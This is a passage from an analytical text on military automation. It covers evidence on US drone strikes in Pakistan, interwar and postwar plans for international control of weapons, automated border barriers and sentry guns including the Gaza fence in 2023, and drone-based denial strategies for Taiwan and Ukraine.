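Researchers have tried several ways around this. Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, argue that the week of a strike depended largely on chance factors such as clouds, a shortage of drones, or the schedules of the officials who had to approve it. They therefore compare weeks with and without strikes in each of the seven tribal districts. Mir and Moore, in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, compare areas where the Americans could fly drones with areas where they could not.

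Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, use wind to test whether drone strikes lead to more attacks. Strong gusts make strikes less likely but should not otherwise affect attacks in other provinces, so if attacks increase after calm days, the strikes are the likely cause. Saeed and Spagat use cloud, rain and the closure of a drone base in a similar way. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compares strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that targeted one but missed.

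| Study | Attacks counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Attacks on civilians in the district struck, in the same week, 2007–2011 | 0.68 a week with a strike, against 0.88 on average |
| Mir and Moore | Insurgent attacks in the area the drones covered | 9 to 13 fewer a month, from about 21 |
| Mahmood and Jetter | Terrorist attacks in all of Pakistan in the following days and weeks, 2006–2016 | Strikes caused up to 19 percent of attacks and over 3,000 deaths |
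| Saeed and Spagat | Suicide bombings in all of Pakistan in the following month, 2008–2016 | Strikes caused 27 to 33 percent of them |
| Rigterink | Attacks anywhere by the group whose leader was the target, over six months | 48 to 70 percent more in three of the six months after a leader's death |

The two studies that found a fall in violence looked only near the strikes, while the three that found a rise looked at the whole country or wherever the group operated. All five could be roughly right if the strikes drove violence out of the tribal areas. *The drawbacks of drones* (Gartzke and Walsh, 2022) finds that strikes pushed militants into the cities, where the government was stronger and they did not know the area, and that they turned to attacking civilians. Johnston and Sarbahi checked for displacement within 150 kilometres and found a small fall there too, but Saeed and Spagat detect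 reactions up to 400 kilometres away.

The studies also suggest how one strike can have both effects. Most of the drop that Mir and Moore found came from fear, which led militants to avoid moving around, stop using phones and distrust each other. Rigterink thinks this also weakened leaders' control over their men. Leaders tend to be warier than their followers of attacks that cost the group public support, but they can't forbid those attacks if they are dead or afraid to make a call.

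None of these results is beyond doubt. Johnston and Sarbahi make no claim about what happened after the week of the strike, so they cannot rule out that militants simply waited. *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"* (Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues, 2023) reproduced Mahmood and Jetter's results, which held up in three of four further checks. The fourth check allowed for differences between years, and the link between wind and strikes became much weaker. The strikes were concentrated around 2010, so if those years were also less windy, the method may partly be comparing years rather than days.

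Still, analyses using three different methods found a rise in violence outside the tribal areas or in the group's attacks overall, and two found a fall inside them. The strikes probably made Waziristan quieter and the rest of Pakistan more violent, at least for a while. The US government could still count them as a success because, according to CISAC's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban lost bases and members from 2008, and the damage seems to have lasted until 2014.

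There isn't much evidence here for the usual explanation that violence rises because strikes kill innocent people and their relatives join the militants. Gartzke and Walsh found a discernible effect on terrorism from strikes that killed militants, but not from civilian deaths. *Precise and Popular* (War on the Rocks, 2022), which draws on interviews in all seven tribal districts, reports that many people there hated the Taliban's brutal rule enough to welcome the drones. Aqil Shah also found no significant effect on recruitment in his interviews. Saeed and Spagat object that Shah's sample leaned towards elders, officials and others whom the Taliban were trying to kill. They add that even if most people supported the strikes, a minority large enough to carry out a bombing campaign could still hate them enough to take up arms.

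### Cheap force and careful force

Air control and drones both let a government fight without asking much of its own citizens. Satia argues that air control was partly meant to escape the scrutiny of British taxpayers by being cheap, and she cites a senior American official's view that drone missions in Pakistan carried no "political cost" at home. Gartzke and Walsh think that drones encourage the use of force where the risk to soldiers would otherwise have ruled it out.

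Defenders of drones reply that they kill fewer civilians than the alternatives. Gartzke and Walsh accept this, and it is plausible because a drone's operator can watch a house for hours and wait for the children to leave. The New America figures support both arguments.

| President | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 48 | 116–137 | 2.4–2.9 |
| Obama | 353 | 129–162 | 0.4–0.5 |

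Under Obama an average strike killed about a sixth as many civilians, but there were seven times as many strikes, so the total was slightly higher. (It covered eight years rather than under five, so the yearly toll did fall.)

Whether drones saved lives overall depends on what would have happened without them. Pakistan did not allow American ground troops, so the alternative was often no American attack, in which case each death from a drone strike was an extra one. Sometimes the alternative was an attack by the Pakistani army. Drone strikes look restrained compared with the army's 2014 offensive in North Waziristan, which drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes.

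Rules probably mattered as well as technology. In 2013 Obama began to require "near certainty" that a strike would not harm civilians. *Double Standards* (2021) estimates that this prevented 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike. The rule plausibly reduced civilian deaths, but the size of this estimate is doubtful. The New America figures show fewer than one civilian death for every two strikes over Obama's whole presidency, so the estimate is presumably based on higher counts.

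Death tolls also leave out much of the harm. Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues used 12 billion mobile phone records to follow people near 74 American strikes in Yemen between 2010 and 2012 (*Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records*, 2025). About 4,500 phone users, or 5 percent of those nearby, left the area for at least a day, and more than 1,000 were still away a month later. People moved even when a strike killed no civilians, though they moved more when it did.

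Satia reports that nearly 200 people supported a single drone patrol, many of them processing its recordings. Software that can analyse the video would remove much of this staffing cost. If lower costs do make governments readier to use force, AI will strengthen that effect.

### An air force for the League of Nations

While the RAF was bombing villages in Iraq, others hoped that aircraft could keep the peace between states. The Welsh politician David Davies set out the idea in *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930). National armies would keep only the sorts of weapons they had before 1914. An international police force would hold everything newer, including bombers, tanks and poison gas. Any government planning an invasion would then know that it faced an opponent with weapons it could not match, so in the attacker's sum its chance of success would be close to zero and its chance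 of punishment close to one.

France took a milder version to the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva in February 1932. Its war minister, André Tardieu, proposed that only the League of Nations should have the heaviest bombers. States could keep some other powerful weapons, such as battleships and long-range guns, if they promised to lend them to the League. A standing police force would occupy threatened areas before fighting began, and a larger force would help a victim of aggression. Tardieu also wanted to put civil aviation under international control, because an airline could turn its planes into bombers.

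Germany objected because the Treaty of Versailles had already disarmed it. It wanted equality with France first and saw the plan as a way to make French superiority permanent. Britain did not want to commit its forces to wars that others might choose, and the United States was not a member of the League. The League's Council also normally needed a unanimous vote, which could have kept the bombers on the ground in the crises they were meant for, and their crews might one day have had to bomb their own countries.

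Britain also wanted to keep bombing its own subjects. Satia quotes its high commissioner in Iraq, who defended air control during the conference by saying that tribesmen regarded bombing "almost as an act of God". In March 1933 the British government proposed abolishing air bombardment, except for "police purposes in certain outlying regions". The exception did not help its case with countries it was asking to give up their own bombers. Germany left the conference and the League that October.

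Iraq also suggests a problem that the planners mostly passed over. The tribes there already lived under an authority with weapons they could not match, and it had bombed some of the tribes for not paying taxes. An international force would have needed a limit on what it could punish, and some way to make the force obey that limit.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 included a weaker form of the idea. Article 45 requires members to keep national air force contingents ready for joint action. The five permanent members of the Security Council could not agree on the size and make-up of the forces they would provide, and the UN never got them.

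### The Baruch Plan

By then there was a much more powerful weapon to control, the atomic bomb, and only the United States had it. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by a group of American officials and scientists, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would have no bombs of its own. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, everyone would know and other countries would have plants nearby too. That government would still need many months to build a weapon, which would give the others time to respond.

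The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added swift and certain penalties for any state that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control and punishment was working.

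That order of events was the main obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Of the two countries, only the United States would then have known how to build a bomb. The Soviets also expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the new authority, and without the veto they could not have blocked them. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks first, then working out the controls, and he wanted to keep the veto. The United States refused because it would have given up its one great military advantage over the Red Army in return for a promise it could not check.

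Dean Acheson, one of the officials behind the original report, thought Baruch's attack on the veto missed the point, because punishing a small country might be possible, but punishing the Soviet Union meant a world war, whatever the voting rules were. The threat was also not very credible because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. Current proposals to rely on a decisive lead in AI raise the same question of why a rival would wait while the leader got further ahead.

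The commission approved Baruch's approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his scientists tested one in August 1949.

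## Sensor barriers and robot sentries

Guarding a border is one of the easier military jobs to automate, and armies have been trying to do it since the 1960s. A border barrier only has to stop people at one line, whereas the international air force that David Davies wanted would have had to reach an aggressor anywhere in the world. The barrier's builders can survey the line, fence it and fill it with sensors years in advance.

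### How a barrier works

An automated barrier starts with detection and classification, as ceasefire monitoring does. When a man walks towards a fence at night, a buried sensor detects his steps or a thermal camera detects his body heat. Software tracks him and classifies him as a person rather than a deer, and a loudspeaker warns him to turn back. The gun fires only if an operator or a rule in the software authorises it. The warning assures him that he will not be shot if he turns back, and any deterrent threat needs such an assurance.

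Few barriers rely on guns alone. A fence mostly buys time for soldiers to arrive, so it holds only if

time to get through the fence > time to notice + time to decide + time for soldiers to arrive

Sensors and software shorten the noticing and perhaps the deciding. They do nothing about the distance to the nearest barracks.

### Igloo White

By 1966 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not keeping its troops and supplies out of the South. A group of university scientists known as the Jasons suggested a barrier of mines and sensors instead. The Marines never finished the section across Vietnam, but in late 1967 the Air Force began operating the one in Laos, codenamed Igloo White, along the jungle roads of the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

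Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the system worked. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each would survive. Some were microphones that hung in the trees from their parachutes, while others stuck in the ground like darts and picked up tremors. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two IBM computers, the most powerful then available, matched each signal to a place on the map. Analysts could then work out how fast a convoy was moving and where it would be when the bombers came. They could not pinpoint individual trucks, so the bombers used weapons that covered a wide area.

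The surveillance equipment cost $1.68 billion, according to the Air Force's official history, *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005). Laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft added $450 million, and running the system took about $200 million a year. The most common sensor cost only $619 in 1972, but its batteries ran down within weeks, and the crews who dropped replacements had to fly over anti-aircraft guns. Those guns shot down more than 150 aircraft of all kinds over the trail in four dry seasons, when most of the traffic moved.

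The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in those four seasons, but many officials doubted it. Its claim of about 20,000 for 1970–71 alone was higher than the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency arbitrarily cut pilots' claims by 75 percent. An Air Force historian, Eduard Mark, later defended the figures because North Vietnam had imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force said it had destroyed. Nalty thinks the large orders of 1971 were more likely meant to prepare for the offensive of the following spring.

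None of these figures shows how many trucks the sensors found. The most effective truck hunters, the AC-130 gunships, found most of their targets with their own instruments. Other aircraft bombed convoys at night using positions calculated from ground sensor data, but General Alton Slay, who ran the Air Force's operations there, doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck" that way. In 1972 the centre also tried to locate North Vietnamese artillery by comparing when the sound of a shot reached different microphones, a method ceasefire monitors can also use. The attempt used more than 700 sensors, cost an estimated $5.2 million and led to 204 air strikes, but no confirmed loss of a gun.

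Wind, thunder, rain and animals, especially frogs, set off the tremor sensors, and lightning set off a type meant to detect truck engines. To check for false alarms, analysts switched on a nearby microphone when a sensor went off and listened. The North Vietnamese destroyed the sensors they found, drove animals along the trail, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool chemical sensors meant to detect people. They also kept building roads the Americans did not know about. When they invaded the South in March 1972, they had tanks that had come down the trail undetected. An Air Force analyst, C. V. Sturdevant, explained afterwards that the sensors had covered only the known roads.

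Nalty concludes that the campaign made the war more expensive for North Vietnam without weakening its resolve. One Pentagon analyst estimated that over two-thirds of the supplies sent down the trail still reached the battlefield. But Nalty thinks such sensors could do better in open desert. They soon did in the Sinai, though both armies there had agreed to them.

### Guns in Korea and at Gaza

A sentry gun combines a sensor with a weapon. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found only three models built to shoot at people.

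Samsung finished the first, the SGR-A1, in 2006 for South Korea's border with the North. It cost about $200,000 and carried a machine gun, day and thermal cameras, and a loudspeaker. It could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. According to SIPRI, it could only alert an operator, who then took control, spoke to the intruder and decided whether to shoot. A 2008 report from California Polytechnic State University said it also had a mode in which it could fire by itself, which Samsung denied in 2010. Perhaps the report describes what the hardware could do and SIPRI describes how the army set it up, but the project was secret and the public evidence does not settle the matter.

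Accounts also differ on where the guns stood. The American military newspaper Stars and Stripes reported in 2010 that armed robots were on the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about four kilometres wide between the two Koreas. SIPRI says South Korea never put them inside the zone, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there. It also says South Korea tried the guns in Iraq and Afghanistan and has since retired them. Both accounts of the DMZ could be true if the guns stood just outside its southern edge.

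Israel began deploying Sentry Tech along the Gaza fence in 2007. The system's heavy machine guns sit in pillboxes a few hundred metres apart and together cover a strip nearly 1,500 metres deep. It can find and follow a person automatically, but a soldier in a control room has to fire the gun. Getting permission to fire can take up to two minutes. Israeli sources say that operators mostly fire warning shots, and that opening the gun's protective cover is often enough to make people retreat. Operators have also shot dozens of people. The documented facts fit "remote-controlled" better than "automated machine-gun nests", the term that New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* uses for these posts.

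The Super aEgis II, which the South Korean company DODAAM completed in 2010, is the most autonomous of the three. It can detect a person at 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres at night, and DODAAM designed it to question and shoot intruders without human help. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must type a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. DODAAM told the BBC in 2015 that every customer used that mode.

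### One real alarm in a hundred

Those buyers had good reason to worry, even if the gun classified movements very well. Suppose the sensors on a stretch of border pick up 100,000 movements in a year, of which ten are intrusions and the other 99,990 are deer, branches, farmers and friendly patrols. The system catches 99 percent of intrusions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless movements.

True alarms: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

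False alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 = 999.9

Share of alarms that are real: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) = 0.0098, or about 1 in 100

The system classifies 99 percent of movements correctly, but 99 percent of its alarms are false, so high overall accuracy means little here, as with forecasts of violence in quiet districts. An operator with a camera can check the alarms without much trouble, since there are about three a day. A gun that fired on every alarm would shoot at a hundred harmless things for each intruder, including many animals and branches but also the farmers and patrols.

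There are two ways to improve the ratio.

| Case | Harmless movements | Wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open border strip | 99,990 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Same strip, better software | 99,990 | 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Strip closed to civilians and fenced against animals | 990 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Keeping almost everything harmless out of the strip reduces false alarms as much as making the software a hundred times better at ignoring harmless movements. A second sensor would do the same if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but they are often related. A deer, for example, can set off heat, motion and ground-vibration sensors.

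This is why defenders of automatic fire usually have an exclusion zone in mind. SIPRI reports that some people think a gun that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may never lawfully fire by itself. Others would allow it where nobody expects civilians and the use of force would be proportionate, and they give the DMZ as an example. The DMZ is closed to nearly all civilians, but it has a lot of wildlife.

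Exclusion zones are hard to keep because they take land from the people who live beside them. Israel used to bar Palestinians from a strip one kilometre wide inside Gaza. Successive ceasefire agreements had narrowed it to 100 metres by October 2023, according to Ynet's *Shrinking Gaza buffer zone let terror through*. A man running at five metres a second takes over three minutes to cross a kilometre and 20 seconds to cross 100 metres. If permission to fire can take two minutes, the narrower strip left operators too little time to get it. They could start watching him before he entered the strip, but he would then be among people who had every right to be there.

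### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel finished rebuilding the 65-kilometre barrier in 2021. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* puts its cost at $1.1 billion and lists radar, cameras, other sensors and remote-controlled weapons. Most of the money went underground, because Hamas had used tunnels in the 2014 war. An Israeli television investigation, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found that the fence above ground got 122 million of about 5 billion shekels, or 2.4 percent. One senior officer said the fence was meant to delay attackers by 15 minutes and could not withstand explosives or even a tractor. Another said two patrol robots were brought out whenever journalists visited and were otherwise not used.

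Hamas attacked at 6:29 in the morning. The Israeli army later counted 3,889 rockets, 57 drones, 114 holes in the fence and some 5,500 people who came through, as JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* gives the early accounts of how the system went down:

- *Sensors.* Snipers shot out the cameras, and the rockets sent lookouts running for shelter.
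- *Guns.* Drones dropped explosives on the remote-controlled machine guns.
- *Communications.* Drones also bombed the communication towers and surveillance centres, which cut the operators off from the equipment they had left.

The army denied rumours of a cyberattack. A source told Israel Hayom (2025) that Hamas's suicide drones, which crash into their targets, did no significant damage to the border defences. That may be true, but video footage shows other drones hovering over towers and dropping bombs.

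The attackers then overran the base at Nahal Oz, where many of the lookouts worked at their screens, and took seven of them to Gaza, according to Israel National News. Many commanders were also in a single base, and when it fell, the rest of the army lost track of what was happening.

There were few soldiers nearby to respond, so keeping every camera working would mainly have given the operators a better view of the attack. The army had moved some forces to the West Bank, and its own inquiry, as reported by Ynet, found that confidence in the barrier had led to fewer troops along the border. Only 14 tanks had crews that morning. The fence was designed to hold for a quarter of an hour, but adequate forces took many hours to arrive.

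Israel had also received warnings. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, its intelligence service obtained a Hamas plan in 2022 in which drones and snipers would disable the cameras. In the weeks before the attack, Hamas tested the fence with motorcycles, small bridges and explosives, and the army reportedly did not respond. Commanders thought that Hamas was deterred and took its preparations for something less serious, a belief that better sensors would not have corrected.

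The Defence Ministry replies that the barrier disrupted more than 30 tunnels, gave early warning, and met its specification, which was to stop infiltration, not a mass assault with explosives. This is a fair defence of the engineers but a weaker one of the generals, who had removed the troops that the barrier was designed to work with.

Fully autonomous guns might have done somewhat better that morning, since they would not have needed the towers or the lookouts, but the drones also struck the guns. Every day before the attack, those guns would also have faced farmers and children across a strip 100 metres wide.

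### Border robots in 2025 and 2026

South Korea also plans to replace many frontline soldiers with sensors. In April 2026 its defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, announced a cut in the troops at frontline guard posts from about 22,000 to 6,000 (Yun, 2026, *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*). The plan is to install new surveillance equipment by 2028, introduce an AI system to manage border operations by 2033, and complete the cut by 2040 (UA.News, *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*). The reason is a shortage of young people. Spider's Web's *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny* (2026) reports that the armed forces shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in mid-2025, and warns that the new systems may mistake animals for people and work less well in rain and fog.

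Ahn would keep the withdrawn soldiers at bases further back and send them forward in an emergency. That is better than what Israel had at Gaza, provided the soldiers can arrive before intruders get through and the alert can still reach them after an attack on communications.

Most of the robots that have appeared on or near borders are unarmed.

China began placing Walker S2 humanoid robots at a busy border crossing with Vietnam in December 2025, under a $37 million contract. Kikar HaShabbat's *'צבא של ממש': סין הציבה רובוטים הומנואידים לשמירה בגבולות* (2025) lists their tasks as watching queues, directing lorries and checking container numbers. In October 2026, the US Army tested a small wheeled robot called FireAnt in Morocco. It laid six drone-spotting sensors on the ground so that soldiers did not have to place them in exposed positions. Indian Defense News' *FireAnt Robot Lays Ground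 Sensor Network To Spot Incoming Enemy Drones* (2026) notes that the Army has neither disclosed how well the sensors worked nor decided to buy the system.

The American company Foundation has offered its Phantom humanoid robot for patrols on the Mexican border. The Department of Homeland Security says it has no agreement or pilot project with the company, according to Origo's *Humanoid robotokkal őriztetnék az amerikai határt, már a tesztelést tervezik* (2026). The current model works poorly in extreme weather. Foundation's chief executive says that people would decide whether to intervene, but that he would arm the robots if the government asked.

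The main armed systems in use on the Mexican border target drones, not people. Eurasia Review's *U.S. Builds Momentum Shooting Down Drones Along Southern Border* (2026) reports that American forces had disabled about 400 drones there by the end of August 2026, some with lasers and others by jamming. One laser system brought down 11 in its first ten days. A mistake can still be deadly if the object is a small aircraft with someone in it, but mistakes are much less likely than on the ground, because far fewer harmless things fly low over a closed stretch of border.

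NATO has the largest plan, a zone of sensors, drones, ground robots and automated air defences along its border with Russia and Belarus. It wants the zone ready by the end of 2027 and is testing parts of it in Poland and Romania. General Thomas Lowin, who described the plan in January 2026, said that a person would always decide whether to use lethal weapons (SITA, *NATO plánuje automatizovanú zónu na hraniciach s Ruskom*, in Slovak). He also said that the machines would not be enough without soldiers (Kommersant, *НАТО укрепит границу с Россией и Белоруссией роботами*, in Russian).

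### Sparing soldiers, recognising surrender

On 21 September 2026 a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers in the DMZ while they were clearing a route for an inspection. The army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, then proposed sending robots and drones on such missions (Bahk, 2026, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*). This use of machines is hard to object to, because it would keep conscripts away from mines. The main worry is that a machine might stray across the demarcation line and cause an incident, so the authorities are studying how to prevent that.

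Robots also don't panic. A frightened soldier alone at night may shoot at a noise, because he could be killed if he waits and it is an attacker. A robot's owner can set it to wait, warn a second time, and even hold fire until it is shot at. A remote-controlled gun has the same advantage, since its operator is somewhere safer. Letting the gun fire without an operator saves some wages, makes it react faster, and keeps it firing if the link is cut. The faster reaction matters a great deal against a missile or a drone, but with a person on foot it is usually worth taking a few more seconds to look.

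An operator can use those seconds to understand why the man is there. SIPRI notes that sentry guns recognise people chiefly by heat and movement. In an exclusion zone, a moving shape is more likely to be a person who knows he should not be there, but he may be a defector, a refugee or lost. North Korean soldiers have walked across the DMZ to defect. If eight of the ten intruders in the base-rate example were refugees, a gun that fired at every intruder would hit mostly refugees, even though its software had classified them all correctly.

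Surrender is difficult for a similar reason. Durden's *Russian Soldiers Surrender To Gun-Wielding Robot as Humanoid Warfare Nears* describes February 2026 footage from Ukraine of three Russian soldiers taking off their equipment and lying down beside an armed ground robot. People can evidently surrender to a machine, at least when they expect someone to be watching through its camera. The robot is advertised only as finding and tracking targets autonomously, so an operator probably controlled the gun. A rule that identifies surrender by raised arms, such as the SGR-A1's, would miss a wounded man who cannot lift his arms or a mother carrying a child.

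Attackers can exploit the same rule. Hamas spent weeks finding out what the Gaza fence would withstand, and an army facing automatic guns could similarly learn that the guns hold fire when they detect raised arms. Its soldiers could then walk up to the fence with their hands in the air. If the defender removed the rule, the guns would shoot people who really were surrendering.

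## Deterring invasion with large drone forces

Several governments now hope that drones can stop an army, although the Gaza barrier failed against a mass assault. Under this strategy, a form of deterrence by denial, a smaller country would buy so many cheap, partly autonomous vehicles that an invader would lose ships and tanks faster than it could replace them. The vehicles have to be cheap because the defender expects to lose most of them.

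### The last 80 kilometres of the Taiwan Strait

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. To invade, it would have to carry an army across 170 kilometres of water. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the 156,115 the Allies landed in Normandy on the first day. China would therefore have to make the crossing many times, with civilian ships carrying much of the fuel and ammunition.

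In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, said he wanted "to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned hellscape" and so buy time for other forces to arrive. Pettyjohn and Campbell, who work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, believe the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. American drones would have to come from much further away, so they would cost more and there would be fewer of them. The Taiwanese version has four layers:

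- from 80 to 40 kilometres out, long-range drones in the air, on the surface and under water damage ships and make them use up their defensive missiles;
- from 40 to 5 kilometres, sea mines slow the landing craft and force them into lanes, where attack drones dive on them;
- over the last 5 kilometres, short-range drones attack whatever their operators can see from the shore;
- on the beaches, the same drones attack the troops who get that far.

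If each layer stops a quarter of the force that enters it, about 6,000 of the 19,000 troops get ashore and survive (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.32). These rates are invented, but they show how moderate losses add up. The plan's main weakness is that one countermeasure could work against every layer. If jamming reduced the share each layer stopped to 10 percent, about 12,500 troops would get through.

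Taiwan would also have little time, because a ship moving at 15 knots covers the last 80 kilometres in under three hours. If each drone needed its own pilot, Taiwan would need thousands of pilots controlling them at once over radio links that China was trying to jam. These are the practical reasons for letting software handle navigation and the final approach.

### What drones have done in Ukraine

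Nobody has tried such a defence against a large invasion fleet, so most of the evidence comes from the land war in Ukraine. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month against Russian forces that had roughly one major jamming system per ten kilometres of front. In February 2025 RUSI attributed 60 to 70 percent of damaged or destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. Around the same time Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, said drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Neither army publishes figures that would confirm his estimate.

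In the same 2025 study, RUSI found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, did not reach their targets. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. If 30 percent arrive and 40 percent of those succeed, destroying one vehicle takes an average of 1 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4), or about 8.3, drones. At $5,000 each, which is roughly what the Pentagon pays and far more than Ukraine pays, that comes to about $42,000, a small fraction of the price of a tank.

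Jamming is a major cause of these failures, and armies have found two ways around it. The first is to control the drone through a cable. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) describes a Ukrainian design that trails up to 20 kilometres of optical fibre, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. The second is software that keeps the drone flying towards its target after the link is lost. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures do not come from a controlled trial.

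Even so, people have flown most of the drones behind these figures. Ukraine officially fields nothing that can select and attack a target by itself, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which also discusses a disputed report that such attacks have already happened. Ground robots are further behind. Ukrainian robots have captured a Russian position, but RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) expects them to matter mostly in supporting roles for now, because infantry can climb, jump and wade where wheels and tracks can't go. Ukraine is therefore good evidence for using cheap drones in large numbers, but much weaker evidence for making them autonomous.

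The evidence from Ukraine also supports only part of the denial argument. Drones have slowed Russia's attacks and caused very heavy losses, but Russia has kept attacking. A government that has already staked its reputation on a war may accept losses that would have deterred it from starting one. Ukraine did not have this drone force in February 2022, so we can't tell from the war whether having it would have deterred the invasion.

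The naval war in the Black Sea is closer to Taiwan's situation. Ukrainian drone boats sank large Russian warships, but they mostly caught ships alone or in small groups, while a Chinese fleet would sail with escorts and aircraft. Ukraine could also replace lost drones with supplies brought over land from friendly countries, whereas a blockaded Taiwan would mostly have to fight with what it had already stockpiled.

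### What it costs to stop a drone

Drones can also deter by exhausting the other side's defences. C-UAS Hub's *Think Tank Warns US Is Unprepared for Mass Drone Threats* reports on a CNAS study that compares drones costing roughly $50,000 with American interceptors costing millions. Take $2 million, a low reading of "millions", and assume that the crew fires two missiles to be safe:

2 × $2,000,000 ÷ $50,000 = 80

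It may be right for a defender to fire a $4 million missile at a $50,000 drone, even though the defender spends 80 times as much as the attacker. If the drone has a 5 percent chance of doing $500 million of damage to a ship, the expected loss is $25 million, so $4 million is a reasonable price for avoiding it. The ratio matters more over a long war, when the defender has to keep buying missiles.

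In a short war, a ship's supply of missiles is a tighter limit than its government's budget. China's Type 052D destroyer has 64 vertical launch cells. If each held one air-defence missile and the crew fired two at every drone, 32 drones would empty them. At $50,000 each, those drones would cost $1.6 million. The ship would still have guns, jammers and short-range missiles, but it would be much easier to sink. The outermost layer in Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan is meant to weaken ships in this way, by using up their missiles.

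The cost advantage disappears if the defender has cheap interceptors. Ukraine now flies small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If each one costs $5,000 and half of them hit, stopping a $50,000 drone costs $10,000 on average. The United States is also buying cheaper defences, and in 2026 it delivered more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). China can buy cheap defences for its fleet too, so a plan that relies on today's price gap could be out of date by the time Taiwan has bought the drones.

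### Replicator and its successors

The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in August 2023 to counter China's advantage in numbers, promising thousands of autonomous land, sea and air vehicles by August 2025. MeriTalk reported that by about that date the Pentagon had delivered hundreds and ordered thousands more.

Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that some of the systems were unfinished, or only concepts, when the Pentagon chose them. In exercises, the software often failed to identify targets or to coordinate vehicles from different companies. It also reports that the Switchblade 600, an attack drone the programme bought in quantity, cost about $100,000 and struggled against jamming. A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications,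 as China very probably would.

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole Replicator portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. The group turned to larger drones with longer range, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’: Biden-era Replicator drone initiative lives on as DAWG* (2025). That choice makes sense for the Pacific. The group's fiscal 2026 budget was $225.9 million. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

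Most of that money is still only a request. In September 2026 DAWG's director said he did not know whether it would come. In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was asking Congress for about $50 billion for autonomous systems through reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. In early December the White House budget director acknowledged that this route would probably not work, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. A stopgap budget will probably run into March.

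The organisation has also changed again. A new Pentagon office for uncrewed systems took over DAWG in mid-2026, and on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with a target date of October 2027 (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The president can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget powers Hegseth wants may need a new law.

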